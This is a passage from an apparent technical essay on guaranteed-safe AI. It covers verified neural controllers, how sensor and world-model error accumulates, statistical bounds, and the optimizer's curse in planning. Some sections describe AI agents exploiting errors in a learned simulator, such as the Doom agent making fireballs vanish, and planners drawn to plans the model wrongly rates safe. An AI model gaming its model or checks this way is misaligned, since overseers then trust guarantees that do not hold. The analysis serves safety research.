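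Waite, Robey, Ivanov and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, tried to learn the faults from data. They kept the geometric model and added a classifier, a neural network that predicts which rays will bounce away at a given position and heading. Those rays get the maximum reading. They chose a classifier because a ray either comes back or doesn't. A network that generated the readings directly would vary smoothly between the two cases and produce many in-between distances that never occur.

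Their data came from 115 recordings of the earlier runs. The recordings did not include the car's position, so they estimated it from the LiDAR readings. They had too few recordings to set any aside for testing, so they trained the classifier on all of them. The smallest version got every ray right in 61 percent of scans and the largest in 100 percent. For the proof they used a medium-sized version that managed 87 percent, apparently because the verifier could not handle the larger ones. This version therefore got at least one ray wrong in about one scan in eight, even on its training data.

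As a second check, Waite and colleagues simulated the twelve original controllers with the learned faults and compared the results with the real runs. Most were fairly close. One controller that was safe in 80 percent of real runs was safe in 88 percent of simulated ones. But another was safe in 40 percent of real runs and 88 percent of simulated ones, and a third, which crashed in every real run, was safe in 29 percent of simulated ones. The steering commands were also similar on average, although the largest errors spanned the full 30 degrees of steering. Waite and colleagues consider the model accurate enough for verification. It does seem to model typical behaviour well, but a proof that the car never crashes depends on the worst cases.

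The classifier also predicts one pattern of faults for each position and heading, whereas real reflections may vary from run to run. A more conservative model would let rays fail in any of several patterns, which would make the proof harder.

The proof they obtained covers one TD3 controller together with a "denoiser", a second network that tries to restore the missing rays before the controller sees them. It shows that the car gets round the corner from anywhere in the 20-centimetre strip. The verifier split the problem into 8,236 pieces that took three hours each on average, or almost three years of computing in total. The same controller had already been safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs without a denoiser. Waite and colleagues did not run the new combination on the car and leave that to future work, so we don't know whether the better sensor model led to a more reliable guarantee. (They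 also describe all twelve original controllers as verified, whereas the 2019 results list seven.)

### An image generator in place of a camera

A hallway at least has a formula for its walls. For cameras, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* reports no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images that a controller might meet. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, therefore replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images. (This is Sydney Katz, a different researcher from the Katz of Reluplex.)

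The system steers a small aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 metres per second. A network uses an image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. Boeing had built a similar system called TaxiNet. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

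The construction has four steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, at positions and headings spread evenly over the range of interest. All of them come from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. Crop each image, turn it grey and shrink it to 8 by 16 pixels.
2. Train a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network, the generator, produces images, while another tries to tell them apart from the simulator's, and the generator learns to fool it. The generator's inputs are p, θ and two extra numbers called latent variables. These stand for everything else that can vary, such as whether a painted dash of the centreline is in view.
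3. Train a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the original is of a type that most verifiers can't handle.
4. Connect the small generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers and returns a steering angle, so ordinary solvers can analyse it.

The last step makes the problem much easier to state, because the input set becomes a range for each of the four numbers. Without a generator, the verifier would need a definition of which sets of 128 pixels look like a runway.

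Katz and colleagues then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. They used the over-approximation technique described earlier to find which cells the aircraft could reach from each one, for any values of the latent variables. The latent variables can take new values at every step, so the proof also covers sequences of images that would never occur on a real runway.

They proved two properties. The first is that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline, if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. This remains unsettled for starts near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where there is probably no time to turn. The second is that, from anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays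 there.

The proof of both properties covers only images that the generator can produce. If no values of the latent variables give a wet runway that reflects the sky, for example, the proof does not cover a landing in the rain. The paper leaves other weather and times of day to future work.

This makes the generator the closest small analogue of the learned world models in guaranteed-safe AI. It stands in for a model that people can't write by hand, and it would count as level 1 in the six-level ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it represents runways correctly. One can only compare its output with examples, which here came from another model, the flight simulator X-Plane. The proof applies to a real aircraft only if the small generator matches the large one, the large one matches X-Plane, and X-Plane matches the real camera's images.

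Katz and colleagues also changed the model during the work. Their first verification results showed that the generator often produced images with odd artefacts when a latent variable was near the end of its range, so they narrowed the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which removed 36 percent of the possible combinations of latent values. This was sensible because the artefacts were not real features of the runway, but it required someone to judge which of the model's predictions were unrealistic, and discarding predictions can only make the proof easier. It would be much harder to tell an artefact from a rare event in a world model of a hospital or a market.

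### How close the generated images come

Katz and colleagues recognised that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, and proposed a way to measure this. Let oᵢ be a training image taken in state sᵢ, and let G(z, s) be the image that the generator produces for latent variables z and state s. They compute

dᵢ = min over z of ‖oᵢ − G(z, sᵢ)‖,

the distance from the training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce in the same state. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning a single pixel from white to black, though in practice the difference is usually spread over the whole image. The **recall** at a chosen distance r is the share of training images for which dᵢ is at most r. A neural network verifier can solve the minimisation, so the search for the nearest image does not depend on random sampling.

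Recall can detect serious faults. Katz and colleagues also trained a small generator directly as a GAN, rather than training it to imitate the large one. It generated only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes, and it scored clearly worse. In the worst match between the training data and the generator used in the proof, the line at the runway's edge was at a slightly wrong angle.

Even with high recall, the proof doesn't strictly cover the training images, because they are almost never exactly equal to generated ones. The verifier could close this gap by also allowing every image within distance r of a generated one, and Katz and colleagues name a combination of this kind as future work. Recall on the training images also can't detect what the training data lack, so a generator trained on 200 metres of clean runway could have perfect recall and never produce a skid mark.

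Distance in pixels may be the wrong measure, because a small change in the image can produce a large change in steering. Waite and colleagues argue for comparing the controller's actions on real readings with its actions on modelled ones. Experiments by Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, support this. In a task where a car must climb a hill, their image model had a low pixel error, but the simulated car still strayed from its true path by 3 percent of the range of possible states. When they also trained the model to make the controller respond as it would to the original images, the deviation fell to 0.07 percent, although the pixel error rose slightly. But a model trained this way is fitted to one controller. Conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a bound on new ones, could use either the distance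 in pixels or the difference in the controller's actions.

### Larger generators

Later researchers have proved more about image generators and built more faithful ones. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, worked with the same taxiing aircraft and the same kind of generator. By analysing two time steps at once, they reduced the region where the aircraft might end up from 661 cells to 240. They also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, using colour images with 24 times as many values as the runway images. They state that safety with the generator "does not guarantee safety in the real world".

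On a version of the braking task with convolutional networks, they divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. They found crashes in 3,463 cells by simulation and proved 2,669 safe with the verifier, which left 3,868 unresolved. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) have since resolved every cell of the grayscale benchmark, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors.

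The generator in that benchmark is one of the least faithful models in this line of work, although the proof about it is the most complete. Akinwande and colleagues compared its images with new frames from CARLA, a driving simulator, and it scored 0.449 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1. They report that it gets the average brightness of the scene right but loses the structure. The comparison may be a little unfair, because Cai and colleagues did not publish their training data and may have used different scenes.

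Researchers disagree about what to do with the latent variables. Geng and colleagues remove them, arguing that because these variables have no physical meaning, modellers set their ranges too wide, and the verifier then has to cover many images that no camera would take. Their model produces exactly one image for each state. On four tasks, it matched the original images more closely than a GAN did, and its proven bounds were between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than the GAN's. But the bounds are narrower partly because a model with one image per state leaves out real variation, such as the difference between pictures a camera takes from the same spot at noon and at dusk.

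Akinwande and colleagues instead give the latent variables a physical meaning. In their model of the colour version of the braking task, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. Anyone reading the certificate can therefore see that it is meant to cover every height of the sun and that it doesn't cover rain. The model scored 0.823 for structural similarity, against 0.489 for the earlier colour generator. So far they have proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 have yet to be analysed.

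To get that far, they had to replace part of the system under test, the attention-based network that estimates distance in the original benchmark, because verifiers handle such networks badly. Within ten hours of computing, the verifier proved 10 cells safe with a network of the original's size and 120 with a simpler one, but the simpler network's distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, against 0.17. Cai and colleagues had a similar result when they let the car adjust its brakes 5 times a second instead of 20. They found 4.4 percent more unsafe cells in simulation, but the share of unresolved cells fell from 38.7 to 3.5 percent. In both cases the system that was easier to verify performed worse, yet a developer who needs a certificate would have a reason to choose it.

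None of these studies tests a proof against images from a real camera. Geng and colleagues compare their model with what they call the real camera, but its frames come from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces, and they suggest training on real camera data next. The taxiing proof's failure rate on an actual runway is therefore unknown.

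### Other tests on hardware

*End-to-end Lidar-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes another controller for the same type of car, which was trained in simulation and not formally verified. It mostly got round a real track safely, but its steering was less stable than in simulation because the sensor noise was different.

Verified controllers can fail because of errors in the model of the machine as well as in the model of the sensors. The controllers in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) had all passed verification before they ran on real equipment. One that was supposed to balance a pole on a moving cart kept oscillating. In a waypoint-following task, one controller completed the course and another crashed. The one that crashed combined a neural network with a conventional controller derived from a model of the machine, and the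 paper attributes the crash mainly to differences between that model and the machine.

Feedback from hardware can narrow the gap considerably. In *RoboBuilder* (2026), AI agents design robots that have to cross an obstacle course. Of the designs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that succeeded in simulation on the first two levels, 67 percent also crossed the real course. After the agent revised the failed designs once, the figure rose to 83 percent. These robots had no safety proofs, but the result suggests that a modest amount of real testing can correct unnoticed errors in the model. Learning from failures is acceptable on an obstacle course, where a failed robot does little harm, but developers of an aircraft or a power grid would want to know the size of the gap before the first failure.

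In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) try to estimate in advance how much riskier the real system is than its model, for the racing car and an underwater vehicle. They bound the additional risk by how far the real system's path can depart from the modelled one. For simple systems they can calculate that distance from the equations, but for complex ones they have to estimate it from runs of both the model and the real system.

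## How model error adds up over time and how it can be bounded

The verified racing cars crashed because of model error. A developer who wants to rely on a proof needs to know how likely such errors are and how fast the risk grows as the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula in a footnote. Suppose the safety specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) provably meets the specification in the model, the policy should also meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

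They offer this formula in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They argue that a less reliable model only weakens the guarantee. The formula is correct, but it requires a smaller ε than it seems to, and small values of ε are very hard to justify.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose the real system and the model run side by side from the same starting state. Both involve chance, and we can link their random draws in any way that preserves each process's own probabilities. Linking the draws so that the two processes agree as often as possible is called coupling.

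For example, suppose a valve sticks with probability 1 percent in the model and 3 percent in reality. A single random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, can determine both outcomes. If it is below 0.01, both valves stick; if it is between 0.01 and 0.03, only the real one does; and if it is above 0.03, neither does. The two processes disagree 2 percent of the time, so ε is 0.02 for this step. In general, the smallest possible chance of disagreement is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two processes give to any event.

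The processes agree on the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If they do, they are in the same state with the same history, so they agree on the second step with probability at least 1 − ε too. Repeating this argument, they agree on all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. In those runs the real system does exactly what the modelled one does, so the proof rules out a violation. Runs in which the two differ may also be safe, but the bound treats them all as failures.

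The model itself may allow a violation with some probability δ. The real system is safe when the two processes agree and the modelled run is safe, which happens with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ − δ. The product (1 − ε)ⁿ(1 − δ) is slightly too high to be a guaranteed lower bound. For example, if a single step is unsafe with probability δ in the model and δ + ε in reality, the real chance of safety is 1 − δ − ε, which is less than (1 − ε)(1 − δ) whenever δ and ε are both positive.

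If a model gives a set of possible next states without probabilities, ε is the chance that the real next state falls outside the set. The same multiplication then works without any coupling.

### What ε has to cover

Each multiplication used the chance of an error given everything that had happened before it. So ε must hold at every state the deployed system reaches, whatever path led there, and not just on average.

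A fault might strike exactly once in every run of a million steps, at a random moment. The chance of a fault at any particular step is then one in a million, for which the formula gives a guarantee of 37 percent. But every run contains a fault, so the proof guarantees nothing. The formula fails here because the probability of a fault at the next step keeps rising while the fault has not occurred, and it reaches 1 at the last step. If ε is only an average across runs for each step, the valid bound is 1 − nε, which gives zero in this example. This bound follows from the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances.

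Errors can also cluster in particular places. A LiDAR model might be right at 99.9 percent of the positions in a hallway and wrong at one corner that the car passes on every run. Which states a system visits depends on its controller, so a developer who retrains the controller can change ε without touching the model. (A planner that searches for actions the model rates as safe may even be drawn to the model's errors.)

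Even when the condition holds, the bound falls quickly. The table shows the bound over a million steps, which is about 28 hours for a controller that acts ten times a second, like the racing car's. The last two columns show how much error-free data is needed to support each value of ε, as explained below.

| ε | Guaranteed chance of safety over a million steps | Error-free trials needed | Time needed at ten trials a second |
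|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.005% | 300,000 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 30 million | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁸ | 99% | 300 million | 11 months |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.99% | 30 billion | 95 years |

### Small errors that never stop

The formula gives no useful guarantee for a model that is always slightly wrong. If the cart's sensor reads ten centimetres low, the model's prediction is off at every step, so ε is 1 and the guarantee is 0, even if the offset is harmless. Most models of physical machines are slightly wrong all the time, so engineers usually limit the size of the error instead of its frequency.

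Suppose the real cart's next position differs from the model's prediction by at most d, and each step multiplies any existing gap between the two by at most L. After n steps the gap is at most

d(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

For the runaway cart, d is 5 centimetres and L is 1.5, because the controller pushes the cart further from the mark once it is to the left of it. After six steps the sum is 1.04 metres, which is exactly how far the cart had strayed.

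If the controller outputs s instead of |s|, the motor moves the cart left for positive readings and right for negative ones. This controller halves any gap at each step, so L is 0.5. The sum in the brackets then never reaches 2, and the gap always stays below 10 centimetres. The guarantee no longer weakens with time, even though the sensor is as faulty as before.

This is the most favourable case for a proof about an imperfect model. It requires a firm limit on the size of the error and a controller that corrects deviations instead of amplifying them. Engineers can often get such a limit for a motor from how it is built. Nobody has one for the errors of a neural network that estimates position from camera images, so researchers use statistics instead.

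### How much testing a small ε requires

The most direct way to estimate ε is to compare the model's predictions with reality many times and count the errors. (This works best for a model that allows a set of outcomes, because an outcome outside the set is plainly an error. If a model gives an outcome a probability of 1 percent and it happens, that alone doesn't show that the model is wrong.)

If each trial has error probability ε, the probability that N independent trials produce no error is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−εN). This drops to 5 percent when εN is about 3, so we need about 3/ε error-free trials to claim an error rate below ε with 95 percent confidence (the rule of three).

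Because the same expression describes both testing and deployment, we can count the data we need in missions, regardless of how long a step is. To show that errors will spoil at most a fraction q of missions, we need about 3/q missions' worth of error-free data. For 99.99 percent safety, that means 30,000 missions.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a vehicle with a failure rate of exactly one per million miles would also pass that test 37 percent of the time. Making the claim with 95 percent confidence would take three million safe miles. They add that the claim might stop being true if human drivers became more aggressive around such vehicles.

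Safety engineers had this argument about software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so observing one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. If the software handles ten inputs a second, it can fail on no more than about three in 10¹⁵.

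They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The other way to bound the error is redundancy, which Dalrymple and colleagues also mention. If two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and fail independently, then both fail together with probability at most 1/n². They suggest that ensembles of AI models might work this way. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the chance of two failing together is about 3 in 10¹². But independence is a claim about very rare events, which makes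 it hard to test. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely miss it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. World models that learn from the same data could easily share gaps.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a failure-free test. If the tester starts with no information and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the system has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. A tester can justify greater confidence only by starting with strong beliefs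 about the system, which need their own scientific basis.

They argue that mathematical proof can't provide that basis on its own, because the formal description may not match reality. Engineers in other fields guard against such mismatches with a margin, for instance by designing a part to withstand more stress than it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no quantity comparable to stress.

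In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their earlier paper and reject the reading that it set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. By then, faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far longer tests, so the doubt shifted to whether the test set-up was right. This is real progress for software, but it helps much less with a world model, because running a simulator faster provides no evidence that the simulator matches the world. The 95 years in the table would have to come from observing the real system for 95 years, or 95 comparable systems for one year.

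They also complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. We would want that figure to judge guaranteed-safe AI, and the seven verified racing-car controllers are one of the few sources of evidence for it. In a 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini was still asking what regulators should do, given that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are so often wrong.

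### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction asks for much less than an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, and in return it gives a useful bound from a modest amount of data. It turns past errors into a limit that the next comparable error will exceed with probability at most α. For the cart's sensor, with α at 5 percent, it works like this:

1. Record 99 runs, and note the largest sensor error in each.
2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
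3. Take the 95th. In general, with N runs, take number (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Use that number as the limit for the next run.

If the next run is comparable to the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the limit only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5 percent. This holds however the errors are distributed, as long as the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order, including the new run, would not change the probabilities.

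The number of runs limits how small α can be. With 99 runs, the most conservative limit available is the largest recorded error, which the next run exceeds with probability at most 1 percent. Lowering α to one in a million takes about a million runs, so Butler and Finelli's arithmetic also applies to conformal prediction.

A controller makes many decisions per run, and its errors can differ at every step. The simplest approach is to compute a separate limit for each of T steps, allowing each limit to be exceeded with probability at most α/T. By the union bound, the chance of exceeding any of the limits is then at most α. But with 90 steps and an α of 5 percent, the probability allowed per step is 1 in 1,800, so the method needs at least 1,799 runs, and each limit is close to the largest error observed at that step. For all the limits to hold with 99.99 percent probability over a million steps,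 it would need 10 billion runs of a million steps each.

The alternative is to record only the largest error in each run, as in the cart example. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95 percent limit. But the verifier must assume the largest error could occur at every step, which makes the set of states the system might reach much larger.

### Different limits in different places

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that perception errors are often worse in some places than in others. Its test case is a simulated car that has to climb a hill. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and another chooses the thrust using that estimate and the car's true speed, which a single image does not show. The method treats the position estimate as the true position plus an unknown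 error and bounds that error with conformal prediction, without modeling the camera.

To do this, they divide the track into regions, split the 5 percent allowance among them, and compute one limit per region from the largest error each run produced there. The verifier Verisig then works out every state the car could reach if the errors stay within the limits. The errors stay within the limits for the whole run with probability at least 95 percent, so the car stays within the computed states with at least that probability.

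On a track 1.8 units long, a single limit for the whole track left the car's position uncertain by up to 0.94 units over 90 steps, about half the track. An earlier method that varies the limit with time reduced this to 0.225, and using seven regions reduced it to 0.115. Of the 2,000 simulated runs, 500 were used to choose the regions and 1,500 to set the limits.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the racing car, this time with a conventional controller that uses a network's estimates. It showed that, with at least 95 percent probability, the car stays 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps, compared with 20 centimetres for the time-based method. In 2,000 further test runs, the errors stayed within the limits about 97 percent of the time. The computation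 took around 200 hours with either method. On the hill task, where seven regions again gave the tightest result, it took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-based method.

Fifty steps cover five seconds of driving. If we treat each five-second stretch as one step with an ε of 5 percent, the formula from the footnote gives a guarantee of about 10⁻¹⁶ for an hour. The car would surely do better in practice, but these results don't prove it.

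Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, drop the assumption that the equations of motion are known. They train one network to predict the next state and another to control the system, and use 1,000 calibration runs to bound the prediction error. They then count how many of 2,000 new starting states lead only to safe states, allowing for any error within that bound. During training, they also reward the controller for being easy to verify. On a task where a moving cart must balance a pole, their controllers had useful guarantees for 50 steps or more, while those from five other training methods had none beyond 20.

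The guarantees are modest. Ma and colleagues allow a 10 percent chance that the prediction limits fail, and they lower the guarantee further because they check only a sample of starting states. Even if all 2,000 sampled states passed, their theorem would guarantee safety with a probability of only 83 percent. With 1,000 calibration runs, the 10 percent can be divided among at most 100 steps, because beyond that the required limit becomes infinite.

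The theorem also assumes that the prediction limits hold with 90 percent probability from every individual starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average across starting states, so the limits could fail much more often from some states if they fail less often from others. Subtracting 10 percentage points from the share of safe starting states, instead of multiplying that share by 0.9, appears to fix this, because the 90 percent then has to hold only on average. The change lowers the best possible guarantee by less than half a percentage point.

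### When future runs differ from the calibration runs

The methods in all three papers require future runs to draw their starting states from the same distribution as the calibration runs and to use the same controller. Waite and colleagues leave to future work both data collected under a different controller and the transfer of guarantees from a simulation or laboratory to a deployed system. The gap between simulation and reality, which caused the trouble in the hallway, therefore remains unsolved.

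Geng and colleagues report a test under changed conditions. They trained the hill-climbing car's perception network on images with varying contrast, then added the same blur to the calibration and test runs. The experiment shows that conformal prediction can validly bound a network's errors outside its training conditions, provided someone has first collected data in the new conditions.

If the car never entered some part of the state space in any run in the data, the method merges that part with a neighbouring region, starting with the neighbour whose errors were lowest. This is statistically sound, because a comparable new run will rarely go there either. But it gives no information about how large the error would be if the car did go there.

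A coupling argument shows that if real runs differ from calibration runs by a total variation distance of at most τ, the guarantee drops from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − τ. A developer must know τ to use this bound, but before deployment there are no real runs from which to estimate it, and a change in the weather or in how people behave can make it large.

### Widening the model until it fits the data

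Conformal prediction leaves the model's equations unchanged and bounds their error. Control engineers also use a method called reachset conformance, which widens the model itself. They add unknown disturbances to the equations, each confined to an interval of adjustable width. Then they record the real system and find the smallest widths for which every measurement falls among the outcomes the model allows. The verifier works with the widened model.

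The recordings guarantee only that the widened model contains past behaviour. If the model has a single adjustable width, conformal prediction at its strictest setting gives a bound for future behaviour. After N comparable runs, the next one falls outside the model with probability at most 1/(N + 1). If engineers fit k widths separately, the bound rises to k/(N + 1). A more flexible model can fit the data more tightly, but it needs more data for the same confidence.

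A model can also fit every recording from one controller for the wrong reason, and then be wrong for another controller. Suppose the engineers record only the position of the cart with the repaired controller. The motor moves the cart by half the sensor reading, so a sensor that reads ten centimetres low makes the cart stop five centimetres too far right at each step. A motor that always falls five centimetres short would produce the same recordings. If the engineers blame the motor and allow for disturbances of five centimetres, their model fits all the data. But if a colleague then changes the controller to move the cart by the full reading, the cart stops ten centimetres from the mark, which is outside the range the model allows.

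The method is most useful for rejecting a model. A single reliable measurement outside the permitted range shows that the model is wrong, without any assumption about future runs. *ModelGuard* did this kind of check by comparing LiDAR traces with a learned sensor model. It is tempting to explain away measurements outside the range, because accepting one means widening the model, which makes the next proof harder.

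### Which bounds could extend to open-ended settings

An AI agent that manages a company's purchasing or advises people about their health does not repeat one short task from a known range of starting states. Conformal prediction and reachset conformance can still help with the repetitive parts of its work, such as reading invoices or transcribing speech. A limit that holds 95 or 99 percent of the time is useful there if someone can catch and correct the remaining errors.

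They are much less suited to rare and irreversible harm. By the rule of three, showing that at most one deployment in a million ends in catastrophe would take three million comparable deployments without a catastrophe. We don't have millions of comparable economies to observe, and even one failure might be unacceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue against relying on tests of AI systems. Such tests assume that inputs in deployment will resemble those in testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that we should expect this assumption to fail, partly because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. I think they are right, but the same objection applies equally to any ε that comes from data about the world model. Building a world model moves the assumption from the AI system to the model, where it is still necessary but easier to inspect.

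Moving it there still has advantages. Evidence about a model remains useful when developers replace the AI system, provided the new system stays within the conditions the evidence covers. A model can also include well-established physics, which people have tested far more widely than any single project could. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation shows that a short test can support an extreme claim only when combined with strong, well-founded prior beliefs. Physics is one of the few sources of such beliefs. Limits on the size of model error for machinery, combined with controllers that correct deviations, are therefore the best candidates for guarantees that last.

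Nobody has comparable limits for how people, markets or institutions will respond to a capable AI system. For those parts of a world model, the formula in the footnote is best used in reverse, to work out how long a proof remains useful. For example, a developer who can defend an ε of one in 10,000 can claim 99 percent safety for about 100 steps.

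## When plans are chosen because the model rates them safe

A developer who claims an ε of one in 10,000 needs it to hold for the plans the system carries out, which are not a random sample. A capable planner considers many plans, uses the world model to predict the outcome of each, and keeps those with the best predictions. A plan can get a good prediction because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. The more plans the planner compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of a model error.

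The main reason general AI is a harder case than the verified controllers may be that it has far more possible actions to choose from. The racing car's network only picks a steering angle, while an AI system that runs a supply chain can combine purchases, messages and contracts in more ways than anyone could list. Its world model will be badly wrong about some of those combinations.

### A thousand equally risky plans

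Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 10 percent. The world model estimates each plan's risk with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest of 1,000 such errors is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below zero. The plan rated safest therefore has an estimated risk of 10 − 3 × 3.24, or about 0.3 percent, while its true risk is still 10 percent.

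*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. With 10 plans, the safest-looking one would appear to carry a 5.4 percent risk, and with 100 plans, 2.5 percent. Searching through more plans lowers the chosen plan's estimated risk without lowering its actual risk.

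A tester who checked the model on randomly chosen plans would see nothing wrong, because the errors would average zero, with a typical size of 2.4 percentage points. But the estimate for the selected plan is off by 9.7 points, four times the typical error. To measure the model's error on selected plans, the tester has to run the search many times and check the plan selected each time.

Selection does help when some plans really are safer. Suppose the plans' true risks average 10 percent, and both the true risks and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the safest-looking of 1,000 plans then has an estimated risk of 0.8 percent and a true risk of 5.4 percent. This plan is safer than a random choice, but its true risk is still more than six times the model's estimate.

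Better models reduce the effect more than shorter searches do. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an approximate formula for how much the winner is overrated when N plans are equally good: σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The formula's result is slightly too high for 1,000 plans. Halving the errors halves the effect, whereas a shorter search would have to compare about 12 plans instead of 1,000 to achieve the same reduction.

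The independence assumption can overstate or understate the risk of error. Similar plans share errors, so 1,000 variations on one idea give far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of error. But most planners look for more plans like the ones that scored well instead of sampling at random, which can lead them towards an error much faster.

### Checking the winner with a second model

One safeguard is to re-estimate the chosen plan's risk with a second model. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for that plan will average 10 percent, which exposes the problem. This stops working if the system keeps proposing plans until one passes both models, because plans are then selected partly for the second model's errors too. With a limit of 1 percent, a plan with a true risk of 10 percent passes one model about once in 740 attempts and two independent models about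 once in 550,000. That is a large improvement, but a fast planner could still try that many plans.

Independent errors are also hard to obtain. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied systems that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built a synthetic dataset in which no assignment could do better than chance. Using the standard method of evaluating assignments with a predictive model, they still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real refugee data range from 22 to 75 percent.

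Bastani and colleagues show that such false gains can appear even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and when one model is used to choose the assignments and another, trained on separate data, to evaluate them. The two models tend to make the same mistakes where data are scarce, because designers restrain their predictions there in the same way. Of 55 relevant papers in *Management Science*, 53 relied on a predictive model to evaluate decisions. Some of the gains may still be real, and one of the refugee teams has since confirmed gains with a method that doesn't need such a model.

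### An agent trained in a learned version of Doom

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives a well-known early example. Its agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks to predict what the player would see next and whether it would die. They then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

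In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some runs, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber countered them by adding randomness to the simulator, using a setting called temperature:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
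|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, so the agent with the best simulated score was no better than random. Selection was only part of the reason, because at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fired whatever the agent did, and any controller would have scored well. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, so its score was an underestimate. But choosing by simulated score alone would have led to the worst setting, and Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to identify the best one.

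### Longer searches and worse plans

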